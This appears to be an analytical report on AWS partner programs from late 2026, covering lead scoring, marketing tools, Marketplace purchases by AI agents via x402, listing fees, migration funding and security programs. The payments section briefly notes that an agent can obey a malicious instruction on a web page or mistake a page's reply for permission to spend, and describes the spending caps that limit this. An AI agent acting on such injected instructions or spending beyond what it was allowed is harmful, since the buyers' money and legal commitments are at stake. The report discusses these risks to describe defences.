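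The trial also doesn't show whether the scores predict sales. The 72 scored leads include any that were scored Low, so many could be poor prospects. Caylent would have to follow the leads for months to find out, and even those results could be misleading. AWS's *Enriching leads* tells partners to contact "Contact Ready" leads first and give "Limited Potential" leads low priority. Salespeople who follow this advice will close more deals with the leads AWS favors even if the ratings don't predict sales, because they will hardly call anyone else. A fairer test would put the same effort into 30 leads from each group. If Caylent won six customers from the first group and five from the second, the ratings would have added little.

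Carpenter valued the information because Caylent's other prospecting tools don't provide it, but Caylent's competitors can also get it from AWS. The Marketplace score describes the customer, so presumably every partner that asks about a chain gets the same answer. A chain that AWS rates High could hear from ten consultancies in one week. Since July, AWS (2026) has also offered partners AI-written call scripts and outreach emails for such leads. AWS tailors these to each partner's products, but the chain may still tire of the calls and emails.

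### Demand Center

The old Marketing Central offered ready-made campaigns, marketing courses and a list of agencies. Partners had to meet minimum criteria to use it (Armstrong, 2022, *Introducing the New AWS Partner Marketing Central Experience*). AWS says all partners can use Demand Center, regardless of size.

The consultancy could start with its scored leads, which Demand Center divides into those ready for a sales call and those that need more marketing first. It would then write a joint marketing plan with AWS, which lets it use any available MDF. Next, AI would generate a campaign of emails, social media posts and banner ads. The consultancy could launch the campaign from Demand Center or its own marketing software and track the results from a customer's first contact to a signed deal.

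AWS says a partner can create and launch a campaign in under ten minutes. In a testimonial on the same page, Carpenter says one marketer at Caylent had a full campaign live in under 25 minutes, where it used to take "four roles and a week". Neither figure measures how customers respond. If every partner can produce a campaign in half an hour, customers will probably get more of them and give each one less attention.

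The sales tracking may also link a campaign to a sale it did little to bring about. If a chain opened one of the consultancy's emails a week before signing a contract it had been negotiating for six months, the email probably had little effect on the sale. Demand Center's campaign results are separate from the attributed revenue that AWS will use to pay partners.

Demand Center can also draft case studies. Chen told Haranas that partners sometimes had to hire an agency for this and can now create the content in less than ten minutes. Marie Scultore, chief marketing officer of the partner Dedicatted, says in another testimonial that the tool saves "weeks of content work".

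Once drafted, a case study has to meet AWS's marketing guidelines to pass validation, according to documentation that AWS added on 31 October. The customer will usually want to approve the text too, and a large retailer's legal department may take longer to review it than an agency took to write it. AWS says Demand Center uses the records of partners' deals to validate the wins in its case studies. Those records can confirm that the consultancy won the contract, but they may not show whether the chain ran out of stock less often afterward. The consultancy would have to get that information from the customer.

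### Wider access to marketing funds

AWS also expanded MDF at re:Invent to include more partners, according to Haranas, who gives no amounts and does not say which partners now qualify. It is unclear whether AWS increased the total funding. If not, partners that already receive MDF could get less as others join. A partner can plan a campaign in Demand Center and still have no MDF to pay for it.

AWS's *2026 Global Partner Marketing Programs Catalog* lists a roundtable event with 15 senior executives and four scheduled sales meetings for $18,250, or about $4,600 per meeting. The event is eligible for MDF, though AWS may not cover the full price. The $50,000 that comes with the Business Value Realization Competency would cover two such events, with $13,500 left over.

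If one of the four meetings led to a contract, the consultancy would have spent $18,250 on marketing to win it. That is reasonable for a $500,000 project but far too much for a $20,000 one, so small partners with small projects need funding for cheaper kinds of marketing.

### The AI Listing Experience

Haranas reports that a new AI Listing Experience helps partners' AWS Marketplace listings rank in search and turn visitors into buyers. It appears to build on an assistant that AWS (2026) introduced in June. The assistant uses a partner's website, brochures or case studies to fill in the listing, then checks it against AWS's format rules. According to AWS's *AI-assisted product listing*, it can also score a listing, recommend changes to individual fields and follow the partner's style guide.

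Partners increasingly have to write listings for AI agents as well as people. AWS's *Search performance dashboard* advises them to include the names of AWS services, the security standards they meet and benefits they can quantify, because agents use these details to match products to customers' needs. The forecasting company, for example, could improve a description such as "smarter planning for modern retail" by including the AWS database its product works with, its latest security audit and the share of unsold stock the product eliminated for a grocery chain.

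The partner should check every number the assistant writes, since a buyer's agent may accept the listing without verifying it. The advantage in search may shrink as more partners use the tool, because only one listing can come first. The tool would still save time, which matters most to small firms that have no one to write listings.

### Agents that help with co-selling

AWS launched its Partner Central agents in March to help partners sell jointly with AWS (AWS, 2026). After a call with a retail chain, a salesperson at the consultancy can upload the transcript, and an agent fills in the deal record. The agent can also suggest AWS funding for the deal, point out any condition the deal doesn't meet and prepare the funding request. AWS says the partner reviews each update. Partners can use the agents in Partner Central, in their own CRM software or in AWS Quick, its AI assistant for office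 work. At re:Invent, AWS promoted ready-made skills for AWS Quick that handle some of these tasks.

Justin Copie of Innovative Solutions welcomed the funding help in CRN's *AWS Launches AI Agents On Partner Central To Simplify Funding*, saying it makes funding "part of how deals get closed". Simone Thompson, who runs alliances at the consultancy Thoughtworks, says in a testimonial for AWS that the firm's integration with the agents handles about 90 percent of its routine partner operations. Thompson does not define "routine", but adds that staff still make the final decision on what goes to the customer.

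AWS's most impressive figures are for its solution matching engine, an agent that AWS's own staff use to find a suitable partner or product for a customer. Channel Insider's *AWS Brings AI Sales Agents to Partner Central* reports that AWS credits the engine with 15 percent higher win rates and deals that close 44 percent faster. These figures don't show how much a partner gains by letting a different agent fill in its deal records.

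The agents also affect how much help a partner gets from AWS. Since June, AWS has given each deal an Opportunity Quality Score, which measures how ready the deal is for joint selling and "directly influences how AWS engages" (AWS, 2026). An agent recommends ways to raise the score, and AWS recalculates it as the partner improves the deal's record.

A small consultancy with no contacts among AWS's salespeople could benefit, because a well-documented deal can now get attention on its merits. But partners may also learn to write records that score well. If two consultancies are pursuing similar chains as customers, the one that follows the agent's advice more closely could get AWS's help first, even if the other's customer is more eager.

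## AWS Marketplace sales to and by AI agents

Since November 2026, AI agents have been able to buy partners' products on AWS Marketplace in two ways. In Agent Mode, an AWS assistant helps a person choose a product and asks for confirmation before buying it. With AgentCore payments, a customer's own agent finds a product and pays for it without a person completing the checkout.

### Agent Mode

AWS (2025) launched Agent Mode mainly as a research assistant. A buyer could describe a need or upload a list of requirements, compare suitable products, and download a purchasing proposal for colleagues to approve. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) quotes Matt Yanchyshyn, who runs AWS Marketplace, as saying that people "aren't searching with keywords anymore". They describe what they want to build, and an agent turns that into a long list of requirements.

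Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software, Adds Credit Card Checkout* that the 2026 version also covers the steps after the search. Suppose the retailer with the stock system wants forecasting software. Agent Mode would ask about the retailer's needs and could recommend a program and a consultancy to install it. A checkout assistant would then explain the price, the license and whether the retailer might need a purchase order. After someone at the retailer confirmed the purchase, another feature could set up the software in the retailer's AWS environment.

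AWS also wants to shorten the security review, in which a buyer checks how a vendor protects data. Julia Chen told Haranas that the review typically takes eight to ten weeks. In a June survey by the software review site G2, which Shao cites, 39 percent of business software buyers named the security review as the biggest cause of delay after they picked a vendor. Two compliance software companies, Drata and Vanta, are helping AWS let buyers examine vendors' security records inside AWS Marketplace.

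Drata's chief executive, Adam Markowitz, told Shao that one review can involve 50 to 60 requirements. An agent reads the vendor's documents, such as an outside auditor's report, and quotes the passage that supports its conclusion on each requirement. Markowitz said this cuts weeks of emails and spreadsheets to minutes, though that probably counts only the agent's work. A reviewer who spent five minutes checking each of 60 quoted passages would need five hours, which is still a large saving if the vendor's documents contain the needed information.

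Chen also told Haranas that, according to buyers, AWS Marketplace makes finding products 70 percent faster and cuts procurement time by 60 percent. Haranas cites no study for these figures, so they are AWS's own claims. It is unclear what the buyers were comparing AWS Marketplace with, or whether they measured the time or estimated it. A ten-day search could now take three days if "70 percent faster" means 70 percent less time, or about six if it means 1.7 times the speed. Chen gave the figures for AWS Marketplace as a whole just as AWS was launching the new checkout, so they don't measure the checkout's effect.

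### An x402 purchase, message by message

AgentCore payments suits small, frequent purchases, often of a few cents each. AWS released a trial version in May 2026 and the full service in August. At first, agents paid from digital wallets run by Coinbase or Stripe's subsidiary Privy, using a digital currency tied to the dollar. AWS has now added a connector for AWS Marketplace that puts agents' purchases on the customer's existing AWS bill. That should make the service more acceptable to companies that don't want to hold digital currency.

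The purchases use x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase developed. It builds on the status codes web servers send, such as 404 for a missing page (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Code 402 means "Payment Required".

Suppose the retailer's agent is deciding how much ice cream to order for the weekend, and a weather company sells forecasts for 2 cents each. Based on SiliconANGLE's explanation and AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026), a wallet purchase would go roughly as follows:

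1. The agent asks the weather company's server for the forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and instructions for paying.
3. AgentCore payments checks that the agent has at least 2 cents left in its budget, then has the wallet make the payment.
4. AgentCore sends the server proof of the payment.
5. The server accepts the proof and sends the forecast.

The agent then continues with the ice cream order. It never sees the wallet's credentials. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Technical deep dive* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, AgentCore keeps them in a secure vault and issues temporary tokens in their place. An agent that followed a malicious instruction on a web page therefore couldn't give the credentials away, though it could still waste its budget.

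The weather company sets its price in advance, under x402's "exact" scheme. In August, AWS added the "upto" scheme for services whose price depends on use, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*. For example, the agent could agree to pay up to 10 cents for an AI model to summarize a supplier's contract, and the model's provider might then charge 6 cents based on the summary's length.

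To sell to agents through AWS Marketplace, a company has to register as a seller, pass the same review as every other seller, and add AWS's x402 software kit to its product. The customer's developers have to connect AWS Marketplace to AgentCore Gateway, so that the agent can search for products, and then turn on the payment connector. Only some products are available to agents so far.

The review distinguishes AWS Marketplace from the wider x402 market. In the trial version, agents could search more than 10,000 paid services through a Coinbase directory. By August, AWS had replaced this with a shorter list, chosen partly for the services' reputation and availability. Unreliable sellers are a risk because a payment record shows only that money changed hands. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) describes a study of 136.7 million payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched.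 The payments totaled $44.1 million and averaged about 32 cents, but these figures gave little evidence that sellers had delivered anything.

### Who sets the limits

A developer can set a maximum amount and an expiry time for each payment session. AgentCore checks the amount before it signs a payment and rejects any payment that would exceed the maximum. AWS runs this check outside the AI model because an agent can mistake a web page's reply for permission to spend, or pay twice after a failed connection.

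Each session covers a single interaction with an agent, so the session maximum does not limit the company's total spending. If the retailer ran 200 sessions a day with a $5 maximum, its agents could spend $1,000 a day without exceeding the maximum in any session. The retailer needs a separate overall budget, and Haranas reports that agents' Marketplace purchases go through the budgets and controls the company's finance team already uses.

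The customer also decides which purchases a person has to approve. It can give agents a budget for certain products and send everything else to an employee. Companies could already set stricter limits through private marketplaces, where administrators choose which products employees may buy. AWS has let companies delegate this job to several administrators since 2024. If AWS applies these lists to agents' purchases, a retailer could restrict its agent to two or three weather companies.

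Yanchyshyn told Shao that the buyer is responsible for setting the guardrails. If the retailer's agent bought 10,000 forecasts because someone had set the limit too high, the retailer would probably have to pay the $200. More expensive products could also create legal obligations. AWS (2026) tells buyers in a draft guide for its European cloud that buying a product means accepting its price terms and the seller's license agreement. The guide doesn't cover agents, but if the same rule applies to them, an agent could commit its company to a license nobody there has read.

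### The case for buying without approval

Yanchyshyn argues for letting agents make purchases independently, using the example of a product manager who asks an agent to build a company website. The login page needs a sign-in service from a vendor such as Okta. Until now, the agent might have had to wait for someone to approve the purchase before it could test the service. "You shouldn't have to approve that," Yanchyshyn told Shao. The product manager may not know which sign-in service to choose, so requiring approval could delay the work without improving the choice much. Yanchyshyn thinks the agent should be free to sign up for a trial, or even a month's paid use, so that it can produce a working prototype.

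He argues more broadly that AI tools can change from one week to the next, so by the time a company has spent three months approving one, a better one may already be available. He leaves the choice to each company but says speed matters most at the moment.

The argument works well for a prototype with invented users, because the company can lose little more than a month's fee. It is weaker once real customers log in, because the sign-in service would then hold their personal data and a poor choice could cost far more than the subscription. A prototype's vendor can also become the permanent one because nobody wants to rebuild the login page. A sensible rule would let the agent buy services for testing but require a security review before the site handles real data. AWS has a commercial reason to prefer fewer approvals, since it earns a fee on most Marketplace sales.

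Bill Fitzgerald, who runs Vanta's work with partners, expects agents to make more of the small, frequent purchases by themselves. For deals of $1 million or more, he told Shao, "you're always going to have a human in the loop". This seems likely, because companies usually negotiate the price and terms of such contracts and an executive has to answer for the result. But a lot of business software costs between a few thousand dollars and $1 million a year. In that range, whether a person takes part will depend on how much authority companies give their agents.

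### Express checkout

AWS also made buying easier for people. With express checkout, customers in the United States no longer need an AWS account to buy selected software. They can use a credit card and either an email address or a social media login.

Chen's examples are small businesses, such as a restaurant buying scheduling software or a marketing agency buying design tools. She also sees a use in larger companies, where the finance, purchasing and legal staff who approve software usually have no AWS account. They have to wait for IT to give them access or ask technical staff to approve the purchase for them. They no longer need an account to set policies for which purchases require a review.

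WWT's Joshua Bushman told Haranas that the change is "probably going to be huge" for small and medium-sized businesses. He said many want quick access to security products from Palo Alto Networks or Cisco but have no relationship with the vendor. He expects smaller vendors in particular to reach new customers. He gave no sales forecast, and the effect will depend on how many vendors AWS includes. A restaurant can already buy scheduling software with a credit card on the vendor's website, so AWS Marketplace has to offer an added benefit, such as a single place to manage subscriptions.

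### Data-as-a-Service

Data-as-a-Service is a new type of Marketplace product for datasets and licensed content. Chen told Haranas that many customers have the AI models and computing power they need but struggle to buy data, because they have to approve each provider as a new supplier and negotiate a separate contract.

AWS handles the sale, checks that the customer has a right to the data, measures use and sends the bill. The seller keeps the data on its own systems and chooses how to deliver it, for example through an API, a web portal or a live feed. Customers can pay for what they use, either at a public price or on negotiated terms. The weather company could offer single forecasts to agents for 2 cents each and sell the retailer ten years of local records under a private contract.

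AWS expects agents to create much of the demand. Shao gives the example of an agent that assesses a possible investment in a startup and gets the company's funding history from Crunchbase, a business data provider. Easier access to data could remove a delay from consultancies' projects, but also some of their paid work if they currently find the data and negotiate the contracts for clients.

### Agents as products

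In July 2025, AWS opened a category in AWS Marketplace where companies can sell AI agents and tools (AWS, 2025). Customers can run some of these products directly on AgentCore. According to *Enterprise agents drive AI growth in AWS Marketplace* (Albertson, 2026), Yanchyshyn said AWS had expected about 50 partners at the launch and got 900. By July 2026 the number was "over 3,400".

The two numbers may count different things, so they don't establish that the category almost quadrupled in a year. The 900 were partners, while *Software growth* (Albertson, 2026) describes the 3,400 as listings. If each of the 900 partners had started with two listings, the number of listings would have slightly less than doubled. Both articles belong to a series that AWS sponsors, and neither gives sales figures for the category.

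A consultancy selling an agent for insurance claims, for example, would compete for attention with thousands of other listings, including agents that large software companies such as Salesforce and Workday sell alongside their main programs. AWS's new AI Listing Experience can help with the wording of a listing, but the consultancy also needs evidence that its agent works.

### Lower fees for services

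AWS charges sellers a listing fee, a percentage of the contract's value. In June 2026, AWS cut the fee for professional services from 2.5 to 0.5 percent (AWS, 2026). In September, it removed the fee for services that a customer buys in a qualifying package with other products (AWS, 2026). The table shows the main rates from AWS's guide for sellers. A private offer has a price and terms for one customer, while a public offer is open to anyone.

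| Product | Listing fee |
|---|---|
| Professional services, private offer | 0.5% |
| Professional services in a qualifying package | 0% |
| Online software, public offer | 3% |
| Software that runs on the customer's servers, public offer | 20% |
| Private offer under $1 million | 3% |
| Private offer from $1 million to under $10 million | 2% |
| Private offer of $10 million or more | 1.5% |
| Renewal of a private offer | 1.5% |
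| Sale through a reseller | 0.5 percentage points extra |

A consultancy that sells a $500,000 project through AWS Marketplace now pays AWS a $2,500 fee, down from $12,500. If its profit before the fee were 10 percent, or $50,000, the fee would have fallen from a quarter of that profit to a twentieth, so the cut matters more to consultancies than it would to software companies with high margins. Caylent's Val Henderson made this point in *AWS Marketplace Lowers Partner Fees In ‘Game-Changer’ Channel Move* (Haranas, 2026), and said the cut had "totally changed" how willing firms like Caylent are to sell through AWS Marketplace.

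The consultancy pays no fee only if it sells its services in a package with at least one paid product that isn't a service, and the retailer accepts every offer in the package. AWS checks these conditions each time it issues a fee invoice. If the retailer canceled the forecasting software halfway through the project, the consultancy could owe 0.5 percent on later invoices.

Consultancies can also bill for work as they deliver it, up to a maximum set in the contract, under an option that AWS (2025) introduced a year earlier. Before that, they had to charge in advance or in fixed installments, which was awkward when nobody knew how long a project would take. Henderson said Caylent is moving toward fixed fees for agreed outcomes, which she finds easier to sell through AWS Marketplace than hourly billing.

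Ruba Borno told Haranas that AWS cut the fee because customers increasingly need several products and services together to get a result from agents. AWS also has a financial reason. Intuitive.AI's Jay Modh expects the lower fee to bring AWS "a massive revenue uptake", including from customers' use of its cloud. AWS gives up 2 percent of the $500,000 project, or $10,000. If the finished system cost the retailer $50,000 a month to run on AWS, AWS would take in $10,000 within about a week.

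### What is left for resellers

The new ways of buying could hurt resellers, although neither Haranas nor Shao quotes a partner or analyst who warns of this. A reseller typically helps a customer find a product, compares prices, explains the license and handles the order. Agent Mode now does much of this, and an agent with its own budget can also place the order.

Suppose a small business wants customer support software that costs $10,000 a year. A reseller might buy it from the vendor for $9,000 and keep the $1,000 difference. After AWS's normal fees, the vendor would receive $8,685 from that sale. If the business instead found the software through Agent Mode and paid the public price, the vendor would receive $9,700. Vendors therefore have little reason to send a ready buyer to a reseller, though they still need resellers to find customers who wouldn't have come on their own.

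Bushman's enthusiasm doesn't count against this, because the gains he described go to vendors and small customers. WWT is also a very large reseller that probably doesn't depend on orders from restaurants and marketing agencies, so it has less to lose than a local reseller that does.

Consultancies face the same problem on a smaller scale, because Agent Mode's deployment and compliance features cover tasks that some of them charge for, such as installing standard software and preparing security reviews. These features are unlikely to replace a firm that connects the software to a retailer's 20-year-old stock records or retrains its buyers. Agent Mode also recommends professional services, so it could bring that kind of firm new clients.

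One way AWS keeps partners involved is the partner perspective, a new feature in which a partner explains how a product works for a particular industry or use case. Agent Mode can show it to customers who are considering the product, along with case studies and the partner's AWS specializations. For example, a consultancy that knows grocery chains could write one about forecasting software and reach a grocer that is deciding what to buy. But the grocer could read the advice and buy the software without ever calling the consultancy, and Haranas mentions no payment to the partner in that case. Because partners may earn nothing from the purchase itself, they should use perspectives to show what they can do for a customer afterward.

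Since April, AWS (2026) has also let resellers display Marketplace products and prices on their own websites, including the details of private offers. This helps resellers whose customers already visit their sites, but it does less to attract agents that search AWS Marketplace directly.

Selling several products as a package probably protects resellers best. Constellation Research's *AWS Marketplace adds solutions-based offers, Agent Mode* explains that one seller can combine private offers from several companies into one. The customer sees the price of each part and accepts or rejects the whole. Good resellers already know how to choose products that work together and negotiate with each vendor. Presidio, an AWS reseller and consultancy, is one of 13 partners that have each sold more than $1 billion through AWS Marketplace, according to Borno. Much of that business is likely to involve large,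 negotiated contracts, where Fitzgerald expects people to stay involved.

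## Funding for migration, security and Bedrock projects

A retailer moving its stock records from its own servers to AWS has to pay for the migration while still running the old system until the new one works. AWS shares that cost through the Migration Acceleration Program (MAP), because a migrated system usually generates cloud charges for years. Other AWS programs bring partners work in security and agent governance, but not all of them have a published payment.

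### How AWS pays for a move in stages

MAP divides a move into three stages, and AWS can contribute to each. AWS pays partly in cash toward the partner's work and partly in credits that reduce the customer's AWS bill. Partners can find the current rates in Partner Central. The amounts in this table are invented and based on the retailer's systems costing $600,000 a year to run on AWS.

| Stage | What the partner does | AWS's contribution |
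|---|---|---|
| Assess | Lists the retailer's servers and compares today's costs with the likely AWS bill | $15,000 in cash |
| Mobilize | Sets up accounts and security rules, trains staff, moves a few systems as a trial | $60,000 in cash |
| Migrate and Modernize | Moves the rest and rewrites the parts worth rewriting | $90,000 in credits |

If the consultancy charged $400,000 for the whole project, the retailer would pay $325,000 of it and get $90,000 off its AWS bill. A little over three months after the move, AWS would have taken in as much as it had contributed. The consultancy would receive only the $75,000 in cash from AWS, since the credits would go to the retailer.

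If AWS set the credits at 15 percent of the retailer's actual spending, and the retailer spent only $400,000 instead of the forecast $600,000, the credits would be $60,000. A partner that had promised the retailer's finance director $90,000 would have to explain the $30,000 shortfall.

The 2025 expansion of the Migration Acceleration Program (MAP) to AI was limited to agent features that AWS described as "built as part of modernizing existing applications, data, or workloads". An agent that reorders goods would seem to qualify if a consultancy built it while modernizing a retailer's stock system. The same agent might not qualify as a separate project a year later, so partners have a reason to propose the two together, even if the retailer isn't ready for an agent.

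AWS says changes it made to MAP in 2024 helped customers reach their first migration milestone 41 percent faster and made migrations 37 percent faster on average in 2025. If the second figure means 37 percent less time, a ten-month migration would take a little over six months. AWS's migration tools also improved over the same period, so the program changes may account for only part of the speedup.

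### What changes inside AWS Transform

AWS Transform uses AI agents to analyze old systems and help rewrite them. According to CRN, AWS said in 2025 that it could modernize Windows-based systems up to five times faster and eliminate up to 70 percent of their license and maintenance costs. AWS has now connected MAP to this service. Haranas describes a single workflow, run with agents, from a partner's discovery of an opportunity to AWS's payout of the cash or credits.

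The consultancy needs a list of the retailer's servers to estimate the AWS bill, apply for funding and plan the move, and afterwards needs a record of what it moved. If these tasks are in separate systems, its staff might enter much of the same information several times. A shared workflow should let them enter it once and have agents reuse it.

Mistakes would spread in the same way. If the first list left out an old server that prints price labels, the funding request would be too small and the plan would have no date for moving the server. The retailer might not notice until it switched off the old system and the labels stopped printing. An engineer who knows the shops would still have to check the list.

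Faster payment would help small partners most. A consultancy that spends $60,000 on the Mobilize stage and waits three months for AWS to reimburse it needs savings or a loan to pay its engineers in the meantime. That is far harder for a firm of ten people than for Accenture. But for the money to arrive much sooner, AWS would have to shorten its own approvals as well as the partner's paperwork.

The agents also do work that partners charge for. Suppose rewriting the retailer's Windows programs takes 1,000 hours without them, at $200 an hour. At AWS's maximum speed, the job would take 200 hours, and a consultancy that bills by the hour would earn $40,000 instead of $200,000. If it charged a fixed price of $120,000, it would earn $600 an hour and the retailer would still save $80,000. AWS Transform therefore suits partners that charge fixed prices, and Caylent is moving to that model.

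A partner with its own migration tools should ask AWS whether it can still claim MAP funding for projects it runs outside AWS Transform. It should also tag each system during migration, because AWS plans to connect MAP to attributed revenue in 2027.

### A free security checkup

The Security Health Improvement Program (SHIP) predates re:Invent 2026, although CRN counted it among the event's launches. AWS's *Security posture improvement in the AI era*, from the spring of 2026, describes it as free for every customer. AWS's own architects and account managers led the program's assessments then, and AWS now recruits partners to deliver them too.

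An engagement takes about two hours of the customer's time. It starts with a 45-minute meeting about the customer's priorities. Software then checks the customer's AWS environment, and the partner explains the results in a 60-minute meeting. The customer receives a list of improvements in order of importance and does not have to buy anything. AWS covers 11 areas, including agent security and incident response, which were not among the ten it listed in the spring.

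At the retailer, the checks might show that a former employee's account still works, the backups are unencrypted, and the reordering agent can read payroll records it doesn't need. The partner would probably prioritize the old account, because closing it takes minutes and leaving it open could give someone access to the whole system.

The entry conditions are lighter than those for the Forward Deployed Engineering Competency. A firm must be a services partner with access to AWS's co-selling program and attend a 30-minute introductory call and an hour of onboarding. It also chooses an assessment tool, either from an AWS software partner or an open-source one that AWS has validated. AWS lists no minimum tier or competency. The delivery partners it names include MontyCloud, Plerion and Exclusive Networks.

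AWS also lists no payment for partners on the program's page. A partner that isn't paid for the assessment has to make its money from later work. If each assessment took eight hours of staff time at $150 an hour, it would cost the partner $1,200. A $20,000 project to fix the problems, at a 30 percent profit margin, would earn $6,000 in profit, so the partner would break even if one customer in five bought one.

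CirrusHQ, an AWS partner, offers a more thorough security assessment on AWS Marketplace, following the method it uses in SHIP engagements. One part of the assessment uses AWS's security agent to test internet-facing applications for common flaws. CirrusHQ then removes false alarms and gives the customer a scorecard for its executives. Firms like CirrusHQ can use the free checkup to introduce the longer assessment.

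The free checkup is also a sales tool. AWS says it reveals "service-adoption gaps" and matches each gap to AWS services, partner offerings and other resources. Some gaps are clear weaknesses, such as the former employee's account, but others may only mean that the customer doesn't use a particular AWS product. A retailer that already pays another company to detect intruders should ask what AWS's product would add before paying for both.

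AWS argues that security is urgent because AI now finds flaws so quickly. According to Mzekandaba, Matt Garman told the re:Invent audience that the industry logged 18,000 new vulnerabilities in 2020 and now logs about as many every month. Garman also said the time attackers need to exploit a new flaw had fallen from months to two minutes. If two minutes were typical, nobody could act on a prioritized list in time, and companies would need automatic defenses. A checkup is still useful because it finds weaknesses that have been there for months, and fixing those leaves attackers fewer ways in.

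### OpenAI's security models and the $25 million in credits

SHIP mostly examines how a customer has set up its cloud. OpenAI's security models look for flaws in the customer's own software, and AWS offers them on Bedrock under two names. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work, and Daybreak Blue to the general models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Amazon said the safeguards on an earlier Daybreak Blue model were adjusted for defensive work. Altman told the conference that GPT-6.2 Cyber would follow soon.

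OpenAI restricts access to models that find security flaws because they can also help attackers. HKU SPACE's *Accelerate cyber defense with OpenAI and AWS* (2026) explains that a customer has to enroll in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program and then request the models through its AWS account team. AWS offered the first versions, released in August, only in its Northern Virginia region. If AWS's automatic abuse detection flags traffic, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days, though a customer can ask it to keep nothing.

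OpenAI is paying for up to $25 million in AWS credits to attract users. According to Newsroom America, each eligible customer can get $50,000, so the full amount would cover 500 customers. Eligible customers must be in "essential services industries", which presumably include hospitals and utilities. The credits cover only qualifying Daybreak models on Bedrock and expire on 31 March 2027.

That gives customers four months at most. If OpenAI approved a hospital on 15 January, the hospital would have 75 days to use the full amount, or about $670 worth of the models a day. A hospital with a small software team might use much less and lose the rest. A partner that wants its customers to benefit should therefore start enrolling them now and decide in advance which applications to test first.

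The credits pay for the models, so the hospital still has to pay its consultancy. This could suit partners quite well, since much of the work comes after the flaws are found. In *OpenAI Channel Chief* (Haranas, 2026), Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's work with partners, called security "huge" for them and said a company can't run one scan and walk away, because "that's when the work starts". If the models reported 400 possible flaws in the hospital's appointment system, someone would have to work out which ones an attacker could use, repair them, and make sure the repairs didn't stop patients from booking.

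AWS and OpenAI also want to automate some of this by connecting Daybreak to AWS Continuum, which finds flaws in code and proposes repairs. Jacob Brackett, who runs platform security at the software company Notion, said in OpenAI's announcement that the combination helped his team prioritize flaws and release repairs quickly. Evan McHenry of the brokerage Robinhood said that Daybreak's review had improved the repairs Continuum proposed. Notion and Robinhood both have capable in-house security teams. A regional hospital is more likely to need a partner but may have less money to pay one.

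The partner should check whether the hospital's approval covers the partner's engineers or whether they need their own approval. It should also plan for April, when the hospital will have to pay full price to keep using the models.

### GEAR and the governance of agents

GEAR (Governance Enabling Agentic Readiness) is AWS's program for partners that help customers control agents. AWS uses it to identify partners with "governance accelerators", which are software, templates and methods prepared in advance. For the retailer's reordering agent, a partner might bring a standard form that records who is responsible for the agent, a set of spending limits and a log of every order. The retailer would then only need to decide details, such as whether a buyer must approve orders above $10,000.

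In its summary of GEAR, AWS says that 74 percent of companies plan to deploy agents by 2027 and 21 percent have mature governance. It cites no source for either figure, so readers can't tell who took part in the survey or what counted as mature. If both figures describe the same group, at least 53 percent of companies plan to deploy agents without mature governance. Some of them may be planning only an agent that drafts emails for staff to check, which needs far fewer controls than one that spends money.

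*Energize and Amplify*, by V, Freitas and Sharma, describes an earlier, similar AWS initiative that gave services and software partners a simplified framework for governing and securing data and AI. AWS's summary of GEAR places more emphasis on speed and on getting trials into production, and it mentions no funding. The most likely benefit for a partner is that AWS recommends the partner to customers.

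Val Henderson of Caylent agrees that governance decides whether projects succeed. She says in *AWS’ OpenAI And Anthropic Coding Integrations To Drive AI Wins Via Security* (Haranas, 2026) that the hard part for enterprises is trusting what a model does in production, not choosing the model. Henderson wants governance in the design from the first day, because otherwise "the project never leaves the pilot stage". An accelerator can save a partner from writing every rule from scratch, but it helps much less if a company has already built an agent with access to everything, since the partner would first have to take the agent apart.

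### Earning money from models on Bedrock

When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available on Bedrock in July, Amazon said the price matched OpenAI's own and that customers could count their use toward existing AWS spending commitments. Suppose the retailer had committed to spend $1.2 million in a year, was on course to spend only $1.1 million, and would have to pay any shortfall. It could use $100,000 worth of OpenAI's models at no extra cost. A partner can cite this as a reason to buy through AWS even though the models are no cheaper there.

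The partner's earnings from model use are likely to be modest. If the retailer spent $120,000 a year on models, a reseller with a hypothetical 3 percent margin would keep $3,600, and a hypothetical 5 percent AWS incentive would add $6,000. The $9,600 total would not cover two months of an engineer's pay, whereas a consultancy might charge $200,000 to build the agent that uses the models.

OpenAI's executives have also talked mainly about services. Jason Adae, who left AWS to run OpenAI's AWS partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Haranas that the opportunity on Bedrock was "significant". He said partners contribute strategic direction, industry knowledge and the ability to connect different systems. He advised AWS partners to join the OpenAI Partner Network and use the technology themselves before advising customers on it. OpenAI has put $150 million into that network, which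 had more than 2,500 members by late November.

When Haranas asked Kapase where partners could make margins, she named Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and then security, but gave no percentages. She also said customers need help after they buy a subscription, because employees have to learn the product and someone has to connect it to the company's applications. OpenAI has just introduced 18 competencies of its own, most for particular industries. A small consultancy that sells OpenAI's models through AWS may feel pressure to earn competencies from both companies.

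Partners have welcomed the arrangement. Justin Copie of Innovative Solutions said his firm would build its OpenAI partnership "with confidence" (Haranas, 2026, *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud*). Several partners told Haranas in August that they expected to win more business from security-conscious companies after AWS connected Continuum to Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and its own coding tool, Kiro. These connections suit consultancies that don't want to depend on one model company, because a customer can change its coding agent and keep the same security checks.

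OpenAI says its models, on Bedrock for less than six months, have grown faster there than any other provider's. The company gives no sales figures, and fast growth is easier from a low starting point. This claim alone is no reason for partners that have built a practice around Anthropic's models to abandon it.

### Helping customers spend less

WWT's readiness assessments and advice on AI costs could reduce what customers spend with AWS. If WWT concluded from an assessment that an AI system belonged in the customer's own data center, AWS could lose the whole project. Because WWT also sells data center equipment, it can recommend this option more easily than a partner that works only with AWS.

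WWT's other service, "tokenomics", deals with the cost of AI tokens. Joshua Bushman told Millward that WWT wants to help customers "visualize that spend" across tokens, software licenses and cloud infrastructure. Otherwise, a company might see three separate bills and not know what one agent costs.

Suppose the retailer has an agent that answers 500,000 supplier messages a month and uses 4,000 tokens for each. At an invented price of $5 per million tokens, those 2 billion tokens would cost $10,000. WWT might find that 80 percent of the messages are only questions about when a payment will arrive. If a small model could answer those for 50 cents per million tokens, they would cost $800 and the large model would handle the rest for $2,000, reducing the monthly bill to $2,800.

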